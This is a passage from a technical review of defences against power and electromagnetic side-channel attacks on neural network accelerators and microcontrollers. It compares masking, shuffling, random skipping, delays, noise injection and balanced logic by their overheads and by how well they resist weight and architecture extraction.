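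The flip-flops make this adder slow. The carry has to pass through all 20 bits in turn, and each bit takes five clock cycles, so one addition takes 100 cycles. The chip can't add the next product to a neuron's running total until the previous addition finishes. If the chip waited each time, each neuron would take about 100 times as long as before.

The chip works on 101 neurons at once. While the first neuron's addition moves through the adder, the chip starts an addition for the second neuron, then the third, and so on. It returns to the first neuron when that neuron's total is ready. This keeps the adder busy, and an inference takes only 3.5% longer than without masking.

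Saving this time requires more area. The masked design is 5.9 times as large as the unmasked one, counting LUTs and flip-flops together. About two thirds of the added LUTs are in the circuits that store and select the 101 unfinished totals. The masked adder accounts for 12% of the increase and the random number generators for 14%. Glitch protection therefore causes most of the area overhead indirectly, by making the adder slow.

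In their 2021 extension, Dubey and colleagues shortened the delay with a Kogge-Stone adder, which works out many carries in parallel. An addition took about 30 cycles, and the chip stored only 32 unfinished totals, which reduced the storage circuits from 5,486 to 1,792 LUTs. But the new adder has more AND gates, so the adder circuits grew from 929 to 1,572 LUTs and the generators that supply their random bits grew from 1,188 to 3,112. Overall, the design shrank by only 11%, from 5.4 to 4.7 times the LUTs of the unmasked version.

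BoMaNet passed the week-long leakage test with 2 million traces, except for a leak while the chip loaded the pixels. A second-order test on the full network found no leak in 1 million traces, but the researchers stopped it because it was taking too long. The network probably has a second-order leak, because its masked gate has one.

The researchers set out to protect only the weights and biases, and explicitly excluded the inputs. They assumed that the attacker knows the architecture, arguing that it is little use to someone without the training data or computing power to rebuild the network. However, learning the architecture is usually the first step towards recovering the weights, and masking does not hide the number of layers or how long each takes to run.

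MaskedNet and BoMaNet randomize the values that the weights multiply, but they do not split the weights themselves. The randomization stops an attacker from correlating known inputs with the signal. The chip still reads each weight from memory unmasked. Because it reads the same weights in every run, a leakage test that varies only the inputs cannot detect a leak from these reads. An attacker might exploit such a leak by first studying an identical device with known weights. In *MaskedNet*, Dubey and colleagues leave attacks that rely on such preparation as an open problem.

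### A smaller gate that leaks

The 2021 article also measured the overhead of glitch protection within a single design. A masked AND gate has only five inputs (two shares of each bit and one random bit), so it fits into an FPGA's look-up tables (LUTs) without flip-flops between the steps. Dubey and colleagues found that this version is faster and therefore needs less storage for unfinished totals. The whole design shrank, using 2.7 times fewer LUTs and 3 times fewer flip-flops.

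The look-up tables still allowed glitches because their inputs arrive at slightly different times. A leak became detectable after about 270,000 traces, while the version with flip-flops had shown no detectable leak with 2 million. The researchers measured this leak on a masked adder circuit, not on the whole network, where other activity might hide it for longer.

They suggest that designers could accept the gate that uses fewer resources. A few million queries would reveal a small network's weights anyway, so a defence need not withstand more traces than that. An attacker who owns the device can usually query it without limit, which supports the argument.

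However, the lower-overhead gate may not meet this standard. In the same article, Dubey and colleagues put the typical number of queries at around 2²⁰ (about 1 million). The gate's leak is detectable after roughly a quarter as many traces. Detecting a leak is easier than recovering weights from it, so the gate might still be adequate, but only an attack on the complete network could show this. MaskedNet clearly falls short of this standard, because the second-order attack took only 3,700 traces.

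There are also reasons to ask for more protection. Cryptographic devices often replace their keys, which limits the number of traces an attacker can record for any one key, but the weights in a product usually stay the same until the next update, if there is one. The argument for weaker protection also applies only to weights, not to inputs, because querying a network does not reveal another person's medical scan.

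A few million traces is still a sensible target for small networks that return detailed answers and process no private data, as long as the tests include second-order attacks.

### Beyond single-bit weights

MaskedNet and BoMaNet avoid multiplication because their weights are all +1 or −1. Most networks need more precise weights, and multiplying masked numbers takes far more AND operations than adding them.

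Some designs, such as ModuloNET, change the network's arithmetic to use numbers that wrap around, so arithmetic shares have no separate sign bit to leak. The range must be wide enough that the real totals never wrap by accident. Lee and colleagues note that these designs require a careful choice of range and significant changes to the network's algorithm.

Other designers have extended arithmetic masking to fixed-point numbers, which store fractions with a set number of binary places. One FPGA accelerator using this method passed a leakage test with 2 million traces. It was up to 38 times faster than masked software and processed about four times as much data per second as other masked accelerators. Its designers had to correct the masking scheme they started from, which sometimes gave wrong results.

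A team at MIT kept Boolean shares and restricted the weights instead. Maji, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *A Threshold Implementation-Based Neural Network Accelerator With Power and Electromagnetic Side-Channel Countermeasures*, describe a dedicated chip of 0.159 square millimetres, made in a 28 nm process. It handles glitches with a threshold implementation, which uses three shares instead of two. Leaving out the random bits, the chip computes the three shares of a AND b as

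p₁ = a₂b₂ ⊕ a₂b₃ ⊕ a₃b₂

p₂ = a₃b₃ ⊕ a₃b₁ ⊕ a₁b₃

p₃ = a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₂ ⊕ a₂b₁

The circuit for p₁ never receives a₁ or b₁. Reconstructing a or b requires all three of its shares, so a glitch in this circuit cannot expose either, whatever order the signals arrive in. The other two circuits each leave out a different share. This design gives stronger protection than adding flip-flops to a two-share gate, but it needs nine AND operations instead of one.

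Applying this method directly to the circuits that multiply and add would have increased energy use 37.9 times, according to Lee and colleagues. The MIT team avoided most of the increase by allowing only weights that are powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Multiplying a binary number by 4 moves its digits two places to the left, so 101 (5) becomes 10100 (20). The chip can move the digits of each share separately without AND operations, so it needs masked AND gates only to add the products.

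This reduced the energy overhead to 5.5 times. Maji (2022), in *Attacking & Defending Embedded Neural Network Implementations against Power Side-Channel Attacks*, reports that one multiply-accumulate operation uses 2.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) without protection and 11.5 with it. The protected chip takes 1.4 times as long and is 64% larger. The area figure includes memory as well as logic, so it is not directly comparable with BoMaNet's LUT and flip-flop counts.

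Threshold implementation works only if the shares are evenly distributed and independent, and repeatedly shifting and adding can violate these conditions. The designers arranged the circuit to avoid combining dependent shares and added fresh random bits where they could not avoid it. A small masked cipher circuit supplies these bits.

In a leakage test of the multiply-accumulate operation, the unprotected circuit failed after about 1,200 traces, while the protected one passed with 2 million. The chip has a broader scope than the FPGA designs, protecting both weights and inputs against power and EM attacks and keeping the weights encrypted in memory. Its designers also considered attackers who compare several operations within a single trace. Such attacks matter for inputs because a device may process a given input only once.

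Power-of-two weights might make a network less accurate. Lee and colleagues report a negligible effect in tasks such as detecting irregular heartbeats and epileptic seizures, but these tasks use fairly small networks, so large image classifiers would need separate testing.

The survey also warns against extrapolating the overheads of masked hardware to larger networks, particularly those that use floating-point numbers. The overhead could become prohibitive for designs that alternate between arithmetic and Boolean shares, because they have to convert the values in every layer.

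### Masking in software

The software method of Athanasiou and colleagues uses arithmetic shares of 32-bit fixed-point numbers and supports fully connected and convolutional networks. Unlike MaskedNet and BoMaNet, it splits the weights as well as the inputs, which doubles the memory the weights take up.

Random numbers were the largest source of overhead. A straightforward masked implementation needs new random numbers for every weight and for every neuron's intermediate steps, so a layer with 784 inputs and 1,000 neurons would use about 793,000 per inference. Across the networks tested, this implementation was 4 to 33.5 times slower than unmasked software.

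The researchers then reused random numbers within each layer, so such a layer needed nine. The slowdown fell to between 2.3 and 5.6 times, almost the same as with random number generation switched off. Nearly all of the remaining overhead therefore came from computing on shares.

Athanasiou and colleagues proved that reusing random numbers does not compromise first-order security, because any single intermediate value still looks random. The proof does not cover an attacker who combines two values. If two weights have the same mask, subtracting one masked weight from the other cancels the mask and leaves their difference. Reuse may therefore make second-order attacks easier, but the evaluation did not measure by how much. They could not reuse random numbers within max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, because the masks there would have cancelled out even for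 a first-order attacker.

Masking slowed fully connected networks by about 5.5 times and the two convolutional networks by 2.3 and 3.3 times. This is surprising because, based on the operation counts, ReLU should account for more of the computation in convolutions. The researchers attribute the difference to more efficient memory access, which their counts leave out. They ran most of the timings on a desktop Intel processor. On an ARM Cortex-M4, a small processor more typical of devices exposed to power attacks, they tested only one fully connected network, which ran 5.6 times slower.

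To keep the traces short, the team tested security on the Cortex-M4 with a much smaller network of two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. It passed a first-order test with 1 million traces and failed a second-order test, as expected for a design with two shares. A separate computer generated the random numbers and split the inputs and weights into shares, so the tests did not cover any leaks from doing this on the device.

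Masking also introduced errors. Multiplying two fixed-point numbers produces extra binary places, which the program must cut off. Doing this separately on each share can make the result off by one in the last place. By the researchers' formula, their settings also produce a completely wrong value about once in 33,000 times. In practice, accuracy changed little. With reused random numbers, the change ranged from a loss of 0.28 percentage points to a gain of 0.19.

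Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, addressed both the speed and the errors. They used look-up tables to extract the sign bit, which both ReLU and argmax depend on, and removed the masked operations that reduced accuracy. Their masked network is 42% faster than the earlier software method and as accurate as the unmasked version. They tested a network with single-bit weights, so the speed-up may differ for networks with more precise weights. The accuracy gain matters less than the speed-up because the loss that Athanasiou and colleagues had measured was already small.

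Dedicated hardware is faster than masked software, but it often supports only a few network designs. Engineers have combined the two by adding masked circuits for basic neural network operations to a general-purpose processor that uses RISC-V, an open instruction set. Developers call these circuits through a software library, so they can run different networks without designing a new chip for each one.

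## What do shuffling and skipping operations cost, and do they hold?

Masking takes a lot of time and chip area because the chip has to compute on shares. Shuffling and random skipping leave the values unmasked and change when, or whether, the chip processes them. They usually need less time and area than masking, but they protect a network only while the attacker cannot tell which operation happened at which moment.

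### Why the order is free

A chip can add a neuron's products in any order and get the same sum, apart from small rounding differences with floating-point numbers. The neurons within a layer can also run in any order, because each depends only on the previous layer's outputs, but the layers must run in sequence.

Shuffling can reorder far more operations in a neural network than in a cipher. Ganesan, Fishkin and colleagues (2023) point out in *BLACKJACK* that designers who shuffle AES usually reorder 16 table look-ups. One of the digit classifiers they tested has a first layer of 128 neurons with 768 inputs each, so a given multiplication could occur at any of 98,304 positions in the sequence.

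A random order spreads the signal of each multiplication over many moments, which weakens correlation power analysis as the n² rule describes. The attacker also can no longer predict the running total, because they don't know which products the chip has already added. They can still predict single products, but then many candidate weights tie, as 3 and 6 did in the earlier example.

In *Counteract Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks by Shuffling*, Brosch, Probst and Sigl applied shuffling to a network on a microcontroller, a small single-chip computer. They concluded that attacking a commonly used network was no longer feasible in a reasonable time. In *Make Shuffling Great Again*, Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues (2025) report the Brosch team's estimate that attacking even a network with layers of 15, 10 and 10 neurons would take about 47 million measurements.

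This theoretical estimate is probably an upper bound, because a multiplication between the first two layers of that network can occur at only 150 different moments, and an attacker could sum the signal over all of them.

### The Fisher-Yates leak

Programs usually shuffle with the Fisher-Yates algorithm. To shuffle five items, the program draws a large random number, say 23, divides it by 5 and keeps the remainder, 3. It swaps the item in place 3 (counting from 0) with the last item. It then repeats this for the first four places, dividing by 4, and so on until every place is filled.

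Ganesan and colleagues found that the division reveals the order. They used an ARM Cortex-M0+, a small processor that has no division circuit and divides by repeated shifting and subtracting, so the time and power a division takes depend on the numbers. The attacker knows the divisor, which falls by one at each step, and needs only the random number to recover the order. A division also lasts many clock cycles, so one trace reveals more about it than about a multiplication, which lasts a single cycle. The researchers' classifier identified the random number from one trace with 100% accuracy.

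An attacker who knows the shuffled order in each run can rearrange every trace into its original sequence and attack the network as if it had never been shuffled. Ganesan and colleagues therefore conclude that this kind of software shuffling adds no security.

Ganesan and colleagues' conclusion may not apply to all processors. They did not attack one with a division circuit, such as the Cortex-M4 that Brosch and colleagues used. The leak could be smaller on such a processor, but a designer has no reason to count on that.

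### BlackJack: shuffling in hardware

Ganesan and colleagues designed BlackJack, a circuit that picks a random order without performing division. It splits the operations into groups. With ten weights and two groups, for example, one group holds weights 0 to 4 and the other holds 5 to 9. At each step, a hardware random number generator selects a group, and the processor runs the operation for the next weight in it. Because the number of groups is always a power of two, random bits can select one directly.

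The full design has 16 groups for each of up to four nested loops. It works out the next choice during the current multiplication, so the processor waits only one cycle for it. Storing a complete shuffled list on the chip would have added 61% to the area.

In simulations of seven small networks, BlackJack increased running time by 0.56% on average. Together with its random number generator, it adds 2.46% to the area of a Cortex-M0+ chip and 3.28% to its power use. Shuffling the same networks' operations in software increased running time by 101% on average, ranging from 40% to 271%. The largest increase was for a network with a very large fully connected layer, where the program has to shuffle a long list repeatedly. Brosch and colleagues had reported an increase of only 18%, which Ganesan and colleagues attribute to the tiny network Brosch's team tested.

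The reported costs are more convincing than the claimed protection. Ganesan and colleagues write that an attack would take centuries, because they assume that the attacker needs a trace for every possible order of operations, and a neuron with 64 weights has about 10⁸⁹ orders. But a correlation attack depends on the number of moments at which the targeted operation can occur, which is only 64. By the n² rule, the attacker then needs about 4,000 times as many traces as for the unprotected network, which took 100. At the 1,000 traces a second that the researchers assume an attacker can handle, the attack on this neuron would take about seven minutes.

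Shuffling 128 such neurons as well would raise this to about 78 days, or to about 14 minutes for an attacker who sums over all the moments. These figures are rough and ignore ties between candidate weights, but both are far below centuries. Grouping also makes the attack slightly easier, because the weights within a group always run in the same order, so the first weight of a group has a one in 16 chance of running first overall.

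The experiments don't show which of the two predictions is right. The team had no chip with BlackJack in it, so they loaded random orders into an ordinary processor before each run. An attack on 16 unshuffled weights succeeded after 30 traces, while an attack on shuffled weights still failed after 1,000. Under the n² rule, the attack would need about 7,700 traces, so both predictions imply failure at 1,000. A formal verification tool found no leak in the circuit itself, which is good evidence that BlackJack keeps the order secret, unlike ordinary Fisher-Yates. This result doesn't show how much protection a secret order provides.

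*ShuffleV* (Narkthong, Luo and Xu, 2025) also proposes putting the defence inside the processor. The design is meant to protect many types of program against EM attacks, including attacks that recover the settings of a neural network.

### A repair in software

A new circuit cannot help devices that are already in use. Puškáč and colleagues kept the Fisher-Yates algorithm and disguised its division.

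Suppose again that the program needs the remainder of 23 divided by 5. It first multiplies 23 by a secret number, say 2, to get 46. It then adds a random multiple of 5, say 35, to get 81. Dividing 81 by 5 leaves a remainder of 1. To recover the original remainder, the program multiplies this 1 by a second secret number, 3, chosen so that 2 × 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. The result is 3, the remainder of 23 divided by 5. An attacker who reads the division learns 81 and 1 but not the original remainder, which determines the swap. The last multiplication uses a method that needs only doubling, adding and subtracting.

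According to the abstract, the repaired version takes 4% longer than a network with ordinary Fisher-Yates shuffling for a layer of 100 neurons, and 0.49% longer for a layer of 1,000. These figures exclude the time added by shuffling itself. Puškáč and colleagues measured an overhead of between 4% and 10% compared with a network without shuffling. The program also has to store two tables of secret numbers, each about as long as the network's largest layer.

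Even 10% is far below the 101% that Ganesan and colleagues found for software. Much of the difference probably arises because Ganesan and colleagues drew a new order for every neuron, while Puškáč and colleagues drew one order per layer and reused it for all the layer's neurons. Reusing the order saves a lot of time, but an attacker who works it out for one neuron then has it for the whole layer.

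The team tested the defence on a Cortex-M4 running a network with layers of 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons. The attack succeeded on the unshuffled network with a few hundred traces but still failed on the shuffled one after 50,000. For seven positions, the n² rule predicts success at between 10,000 and 45,000 traces, so the defence held at least as well as expected. The attack did find the sign of the weight, which the researchers attributed to the mostly positive values in their set-up. The number of layers and neurons also remained visible in the trace, but the team had not tried to hide it.

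The researchers did not sum the signal over the seven positions, and they leave an attack method suited to misaligned traces to future work. They also did not repeat the division attack on the repaired program. Their experiment would have come out much the same with ordinary Fisher-Yates, so the claim that the leak is closed depends on their mathematical argument. For a layer with 20 inputs, they calculate that an attacker would have to try about 2⁴⁵ combinations of secret numbers, which would take about a million years at one per second. This assumes that nothing else leaks, but the final multiplication might, because it subtracts the divisor only when the intermediate value is large enough, and power or timing could reveal when that happens.

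Fisher-Yates is still a common starting point for new defences. In *Cracking the AI Nut*, Wu, Wu and colleagues base a shuffling countermeasure for neural networks on it.

### Parallel chips have less to shuffle

A microcontroller performs one multiplication at a time, so it can run the multiplications in a layer in any order. A parallel chip has fewer separate steps to reorder. The unprotected version of MaskedNet's hardware finishes roughly one neuron per clock cycle, with all 784 products of a first-layer neuron computed in the same cycle. It could shuffle the 1,024 neurons of that layer, but reordering the products within a neuron would help little because the chip's total power in that cycle would hardly change. A chip that computed a whole layer at once could not shuffle the operations within it.

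Caches are another obstacle to shuffling on larger chips. The Cortex-M0+ has no cache, so it reads weights equally fast in any order. Processors with caches work best when a program reads neighbouring data together, which a random order would often prevent.

Specialized hardware can still shuffle if it works sequentially. Dubey and colleagues added a simple form of shuffling to their masked design with a single adder. The chip starts at a random neuron, continues to the end of the layer, and then processes the neurons before the starting point. This added only 16 look-up tables and 10 flip-flops, and took no measurable extra time.

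The 784 inputs were left unshuffled because 784 is not a power of two. A fair random choice among them needs a generator whose running time varies, and that variation could itself leak information. BlackJack's groups avoid this problem.

A random starting point is a weak form of shuffling, because anyone who finds the start in a trace knows the entire order. Ganesan and colleagues cite work on ciphers that found little benefit in it. Dubey and colleagues, however, saw lower leakage scores while the chip processed the pixels. They also considered an attacker who converts the traces into frequencies. This can cancel the effect of shuffling, which only moves the signal in time. Their design passed a leakage test on 2 million traces converted this way, but they credit this to the masking.

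### MACPruning: skipping operations at random

Image classifiers often still work when part of the picture is missing. *MACPruning* (Ding, Gongye and colleagues, 2025) uses this tolerance as a defence. For each inference, the device ignores a random selection of input pixels and skips the multiplications that use them.

A skipped multiplication leaves no signal in that trace, and every later one happens earlier. The running total also depends on which products are missing, so the attacker cannot easily predict it. Targeting single products instead works poorly, because 191 of the 256 possible values of an 8-bit weight are tied with other values.

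The defence covers only the first layer. Attackers usually need one layer's outputs to attack the next, so the researchers expect that protecting the first layer will also protect the rest.

Their formula for the protection is

R = 1 / (p² × max(p, 1 − p)²⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾)

where R is the factor by which the number of traces rises, p is the share of pixels the device keeps and j is the position of the targeted weight in the original order. If the device keeps half the pixels, R is 4ʲ. The fifth weight then takes about 1,000 times as many traces as without the defence, and the tenth about a million times as many. Ding and colleagues measured EM signals from a Cortex-M4 and found that the loss of signal closely matched the formula.

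The exponential growth in R assumes that the attacker follows just one of the many possible sequences of kept and skipped operations. Ding and colleagues also calculated a limit for an attacker who could combine all the sequences that put the targeted operation at the same moment. With half the pixels kept, R then grows roughly linearly rather than exponentially. It is about 6.3 × j for the jth weight, so it reaches 1,000 only at about the 160th. The researchers regard such an attack as theoretical. They also argue that it would do limited harm to MobileNetV2, an image classifier for small devices, because the first 160 weights are less than a fifth of the 864 in its first layer.

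Skipping pixels regardless of their importance reduces accuracy on all but the simplest pictures. The researchers therefore trained a map of the pixels that matter most, which the device never skips. In one setting, these make up 40% of the pixels, and the device keeps each of the others with a probability of one half, so 70% remain on average. The important pixels tend to lie near the centre of the picture, while the computation starts in a corner, so the device has usually skipped several pixels before it reaches an important one, which shifts the timing.

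The researchers tested three networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. In both versions below, the device keeps 70% of the pixels. The paper reports losses relative to the original accuracy, and this report converts them into percentage points.

| Network | Original accuracy | Loss, random skipping | Loss, with map | Added time, random skipping | Added time, with map |
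|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 93.15% | 3.2 points | 1.6 points | 0.27% | 0.61% |
| DenseNet121 | 94.06% | 5.4 points | 2.6 points | 0.26% | 0.58% |
| GoogleNet | 92.84% | 3.5 points | 2.7 points | 1.01% | 2.23% |

The added time is small because only the first layer changes. The accuracy loss is more serious. MobileNetV2's accuracy falls by 1.6 points, which means it makes almost a quarter more errors.

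### Double Strike

The map that preserves accuracy also helps the attacker. *Double Strike* (2026) exploits the fact that the device follows a different path through the program for an important pixel, an unimportant pixel that it keeps and an unimportant pixel that it skips. Each path produces a stretch of signal with its own length and shape. An attacker who can tell these stretches apart knows what the device did in each run, so the randomness no longer hides anything. The attacker can then line up the important multiplications across all traces and carry out the usual correlation attack.

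The experiment ran on a ChipWhisperer-Lite, a common test board for side-channel research, with a Cortex-M4 processor. The protected layer had five neurons with 32 inputs each, and the researchers targeted seven weights per neuron. Five of the seven were important, for a total of 25 across the layer. Ordinary correlation analysis recovered 3 of these 25 (12%) from 50,000 traces, while the new method recovered 24 (96%) from the same traces. The attack on the unprotected network had also failed to recover the remaining weight, so the defence may have done nothing to protect it.

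The method also recovered all ten targeted unimportant weights, which the researchers had not expected. The processor apparently leaks some information about a weight while it handles the next one, and each of these weights came just before an important one.

The test made the attack easier in some ways. The researchers assumed that all earlier weights were known when they attacked each weight, and their network was far smaller than MobileNetV2. They also wrote their own version of MACPruning because its designers had not released theirs, and another version might produce less distinct patterns. However, the published description of MACPruning includes the conditional steps that cause the leak.

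Better programming would hide some of these patterns, but *Double Strike* argues that the underlying flaw is the rule for choosing which pixels to skip. Even if important and unimportant multiplications look identical when performed, an attacker who can tell skipped multiplications from performed ones can compare many runs and identify the important ones, because the device never skips them. If the device skips each unimportant pixel half of the time, the chance that a given one is never skipped in 20 runs is about one in a million. The researchers described this second attack but did not carry it out.

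Their argument is convincing because the map is meant to protect accuracy. The device must therefore always process the pixels that matter most, so the weights an attacker most wants appear in every trace. A designer could replace each skipped multiplication with a dummy that looks the same, but this would take extra time, and later operations would no longer shift. Ding and colleagues' version without a map has no fixed set of important pixels to find, but it loses more accuracy, and an attacker might still see which operations it skips in each run.

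### Random delays

Desynchronization keeps the order of the operations and inserts random pauses. Breier, Jap and colleagues (2023) used it in *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* to hide which activation function a network applies after each sum. Run time can reveal this part of the architecture. On their Cortex-M4, ReLU took about 0.02 milliseconds, sigmoid about 0.45 and tanh about 0.52.

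With random delays, all three activation functions took between roughly 3 and 10 milliseconds, and the separate clusters of run times disappeared. The defended functions also passed a leakage test with 5,000 runs on a fixed input and 5,000 on random inputs. But that test checks whether run time depends on the input, whereas the attacker wants to know which function is running. With the defence, ReLU averaged 6.31 milliseconds and sigmoid 6.72, so most of the original difference remains. If the delays spread evenly over the measured range, about 1,000 runs of each function would distinguish them at the usual t-test threshold of 4.5.

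Breier and colleagues put the overhead at 2.8% to 11%, although one passage gives the lower figure as 2.6%. They calculated this by adding up the times of the individual operations for a single neuron with 4,096 inputs in VGG-19, a large image classifier. The defence makes ReLU take about 300 times as long, but such a neuron already spends about 90 milliseconds on multiplications and additions, so a few more milliseconds make little difference. By the same timings, a neuron with 100 inputs would run almost four times slower, which makes the defence unattractive for the small networks that microcontrollers usually run.

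The delays do not protect the weights, and longer or more frequent delays might not either. *Double Strike* lists several attacks on ciphers in which the attackers recognized random delays by their pattern in the trace and removed them.

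## What do noise, balanced circuits, shields and alternating weights cost?

Shuffling, skipping and random delays change when a chip handles each value. A designer can also leave the schedule unchanged and reduce the useful signal relative to the noise. By the 1/ρ² rule, doubling the size of the noise or halving the signal multiplies the number of traces an attacker needs by about four. Increasing that number a hundredfold takes ten times as much noise, and the noise source uses power during every inference.

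### Random noise and averaging

Designers often generate noise with ring oscillators, which are loops with an odd number of inverters, gates that turn a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. Because the number is odd, the signals in the loop never stop flipping, which draws current. A designer can place many of these loops beside the network's circuits and turn them on and off at random. They suit FPGAs because designers can build them from ordinary look-up tables (LUTs) alone.

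Random noise doesn't stop an attacker who can repeat the measurement. A model's architecture is the same in every run, so averaging 100 traces preserves the pattern of the layers and shrinks the random fluctuations to a tenth of their size. Correlation power analysis also reduces the effect of noise, because it combines all the traces.

*Defense against ML-based Power Side-channel Attacks on DNN Accelerators with Adversarial Attacks* (Yan, Chang and Zhang, 2023) collects figures for plain noise, but they come from circuits that run AES, not neural networks. One design, the active fence, uses sensors to control an array of ring oscillators that smooths out voltage changes. With the fence, recovering the key took about 300,000 traces, 167 times as many as without it. The fence doubled the FPGA area and raised power consumption by half.

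Chen, Goins and colleagues (2023), in *Island-based Random Dynamic Voltage Scaling vs ML-Enhanced Power Side-Channel Attacks*, instead varied the supply voltage at random, again on AES. A machine-learning attack worked when the chip had three or fewer independent voltages, but failed with 200,000 traces against a version with four.

Parallel hardware makes some noise of its own, but that noise is not a reliable defense. In *Power-Based Attacks on Spatial DNN Accelerators*, Li, Tiwari and Orshansky (2021) attacked small arrays of multipliers on an FPGA. A standard attack recovered the weights from a row of three multipliers with 20,000 traces, but failed on a three-by-three grid even with 460,000. A profiled attack, in which the attacker first studies how the hardware leaks when the secret values are known, recovered all the grid's weights with 40,000 traces.

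### AIAShield: noise that misleads a learned attack

Yan and colleagues designed AIAShield for FPGAs that several cloud customers share. The attacker is another customer, who builds a voltage sensor on the same chip and trains a neural network to infer the sequence of layers in the victim's model from the sensor's traces. Such a network can tolerate a fair amount of random noise but is vulnerable to adversarial examples, so AIAShield adds noise designed to mislead it.

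The defender first trains a substitute for the attacker's network, using traces from the same type of board. An algorithm then calculates which small changes to the trace would mislead the substitute, and ring oscillators reproduce these changes while the protected network runs. This requires precise control, because the voltage briefly drops too far when the oscillators start and rises too far when they stop. The team therefore calibrated 321 noise levels by measurement.

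In one version, the noise causes as many errors as possible. But a wrong architecture may work as well as the right one, so a second version steers the attacker towards a poor architecture. For CIFAR-10, the defender's search selected a network with one convolutional layer and one fully connected layer, which reached only 40.0% accuracy.

Yan and colleagues tested the second version on NVIDIA's open-source accelerator, NVDLA, with 200 randomly generated networks for each set of images. They trained every architecture that the attacker extracted and measured its accuracy:

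| Noise | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|
| (Victim's own networks) | 60.3% | 95.4% |
| Plain random noise | 51.8% | 96.1% |
| Random noise added to a sine wave | 63.0% | 96.2% |
| Active fence | 51.5% | 97.3% |
| AIAShield | 42.9% | 93.8% |

The digits are so easy to classify that even the worst architecture the defender found reached 92.5% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the active fence and the sine wave caused about as many errors in the extracted layer sequence as AIAShield did, so AIAShield's advantage came from which errors it caused. That advantage shrank when the attacker's network differed from the defender's substitute. Four other attack networks extracted architectures that reached 45.1% to 49.9% accuracy, not far below the results for plain noise and the active fence.

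The noise generator's 2,048 ring oscillators and control circuits use 8,251 LUTs and 170 flip-flops, which adds 10.1% to the accelerator's LUTs and 0.1% to its flip-flops. This is the smallest relative increase among the defences Yan and colleagues compared, but the accelerator, NVDLA, is large, with roughly 82,000 LUTs. By their figures, masking in BoMaNet adds about 8,000 LUTs to a circuit with fewer than 2,000, so the two defences add about the same amount of logic. Yan and colleagues did not report measurements of added power or running time.

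AIAShield's noise pattern is the same in every run of a given network, so averaging does not remove it. That also means it should do little to protect weights, because correlation analysis relies on differences between runs, and adding the same amount to every run leaves the correlation unchanged. The experiments covered only architecture theft. They did not include an attacker who trains on traces that contain the noise, which is an obvious next step for someone who knows about the defence.

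### Balanced logic

Balanced circuits are designed to draw the same power whatever the data. The best-known type is dual-rail precharge logic, which *Formally Proved Security of Assembly Code Against Power Analysis* (2015) explains for cryptographic code. Two wires carry each bit, as (0, 1) for a 0 and (1, 0) for a 1. The circuit resets both wires to 0 before each step, so exactly one wire rises to 1 in every step, whatever the value of the bit.

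Each gate needs a partner that computes the opposite output. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so its partner is an OR gate that outputs 1 if either input is 0. This roughly doubles the logic, and the reset takes up part of each cycle. *Power Side Channels in Security ICs* (2016) describes further circuitry that designers have added because the two wires must also have the same electrical load. A longer wire draws more current when its voltage rises, and the difference reveals the bit. MaskedNet used these gates for its sign bit, which reduced the leak but did not remove it.

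Balanced switching also does not remove static leakage, the small current that a circuit draws when nothing switches. This current depends on the stored values, and an attacker can measure it for as long as those values stay in the circuit. *Static Leakage in Dual-Rail Precharge Logics* examines this problem in cryptographic hardware, for a dual-rail style that is among the most effective but has a high overhead.

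For neural networks, a designer may be able to balance only the part that leaks most. *Make it Darker* (Mir, El Arrassi and colleagues, 2026) does this for a chip that uses single-bit weights and multiplies inside its memory. The chip feeds 128 one-bit products into a counter, which adds up the ones. An ordinary counter changes only when it receives a 1, and the number of bits that flip depends on the count. For example, going from 7 (0111) to 8 (1000) flips four bits, while going from 8 to 9 (1001) flips one.

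The new counter uses Gray code, an ordering of binary numbers in which every step flips exactly one bit. It also steps on every input, alternating between up and down for zeros so that each pair of zeros cancels out. If the number of zeros is odd, the circuit subtracts one at the end. For the inputs 0, 1, 0, 1, the counter reads 1, 2, 1, 2 and ends on the correct total of 2. A second circuit shuffles the order in which the products arrive.

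Together, the two circuits add 37% to the area and 51.2% to the power, with no extra running time. The team collected a million traces from an FPGA version and reports that it resisted correlation power analysis and kept leakage at safe levels. Their theoretical estimate that an attack would take an impossible number of traces is less convincing, because it relies on the complete order of all 128 products almost never repeating. As with BlackJack, a correlation attack depends on where one product can appear. The shuffling circuit picks from eight products at a time, so each has only eight possible positions, and the n² rule gives a factor of 64. Any protection beyond that has to come from the balanced counter.

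*Periphery-Aware Power Side-Channel Hardening for Digital CIM-BNN Accelerators* tested several counter designs on the same kind of chip. Combining an equalized number of bit flips with a duplicate circuit that evens out the power worked better than traditional dual-rail logic.

### Power compensation, filters and shields

A chip can estimate how much power it is using and draw enough extra to keep the total constant, instead of balancing every gate. Lee and colleagues describe a 2023 neural network chip by Fang and colleagues that combines this method with shuffling. The chip randomizes both the order of the multiplications and which processing unit performs each one, and it uses a regression model to estimate the power these units draw.

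Compensation makes the total power harder to interpret, but a small EM probe can pick up one part of the chip, where the current still varies. Assigning multiplications to random units helps here by making it harder for the attacker to know which multiplication the probe is recording. Lee and colleagues list this chip among defences that need around twice the area and power, or more, to run at the original speed. That is more than the balanced counter's 37% and 51.2%, but Fang and colleagues' defence covers the multiplications themselves.

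*Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* (Das, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a small reconfigurable area to chips that run language models. This area could hold noise generators or switch between circuits that do the same job but have different structures. The paper rates the hardware and performance overhead as medium but gives no measurements.

A filter between a circuit and its power supply smooths the current that an attacker can measure from outside. *Switch Capacitor-Based Time-Varying Transfer Function for FCN and CNN MLSCA-Resistant AES256* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2024) uses switched capacitors to keep changing how the chip's activity appears in the measured signal. The design is meant to confuse attacks that use neural networks, but the circuit it protects runs AES rather than a neural network. A filter at the supply pins would also do little against another customer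 on a shared FPGA, because that customer's sensor is on the same side of the filter as the victim's circuit.

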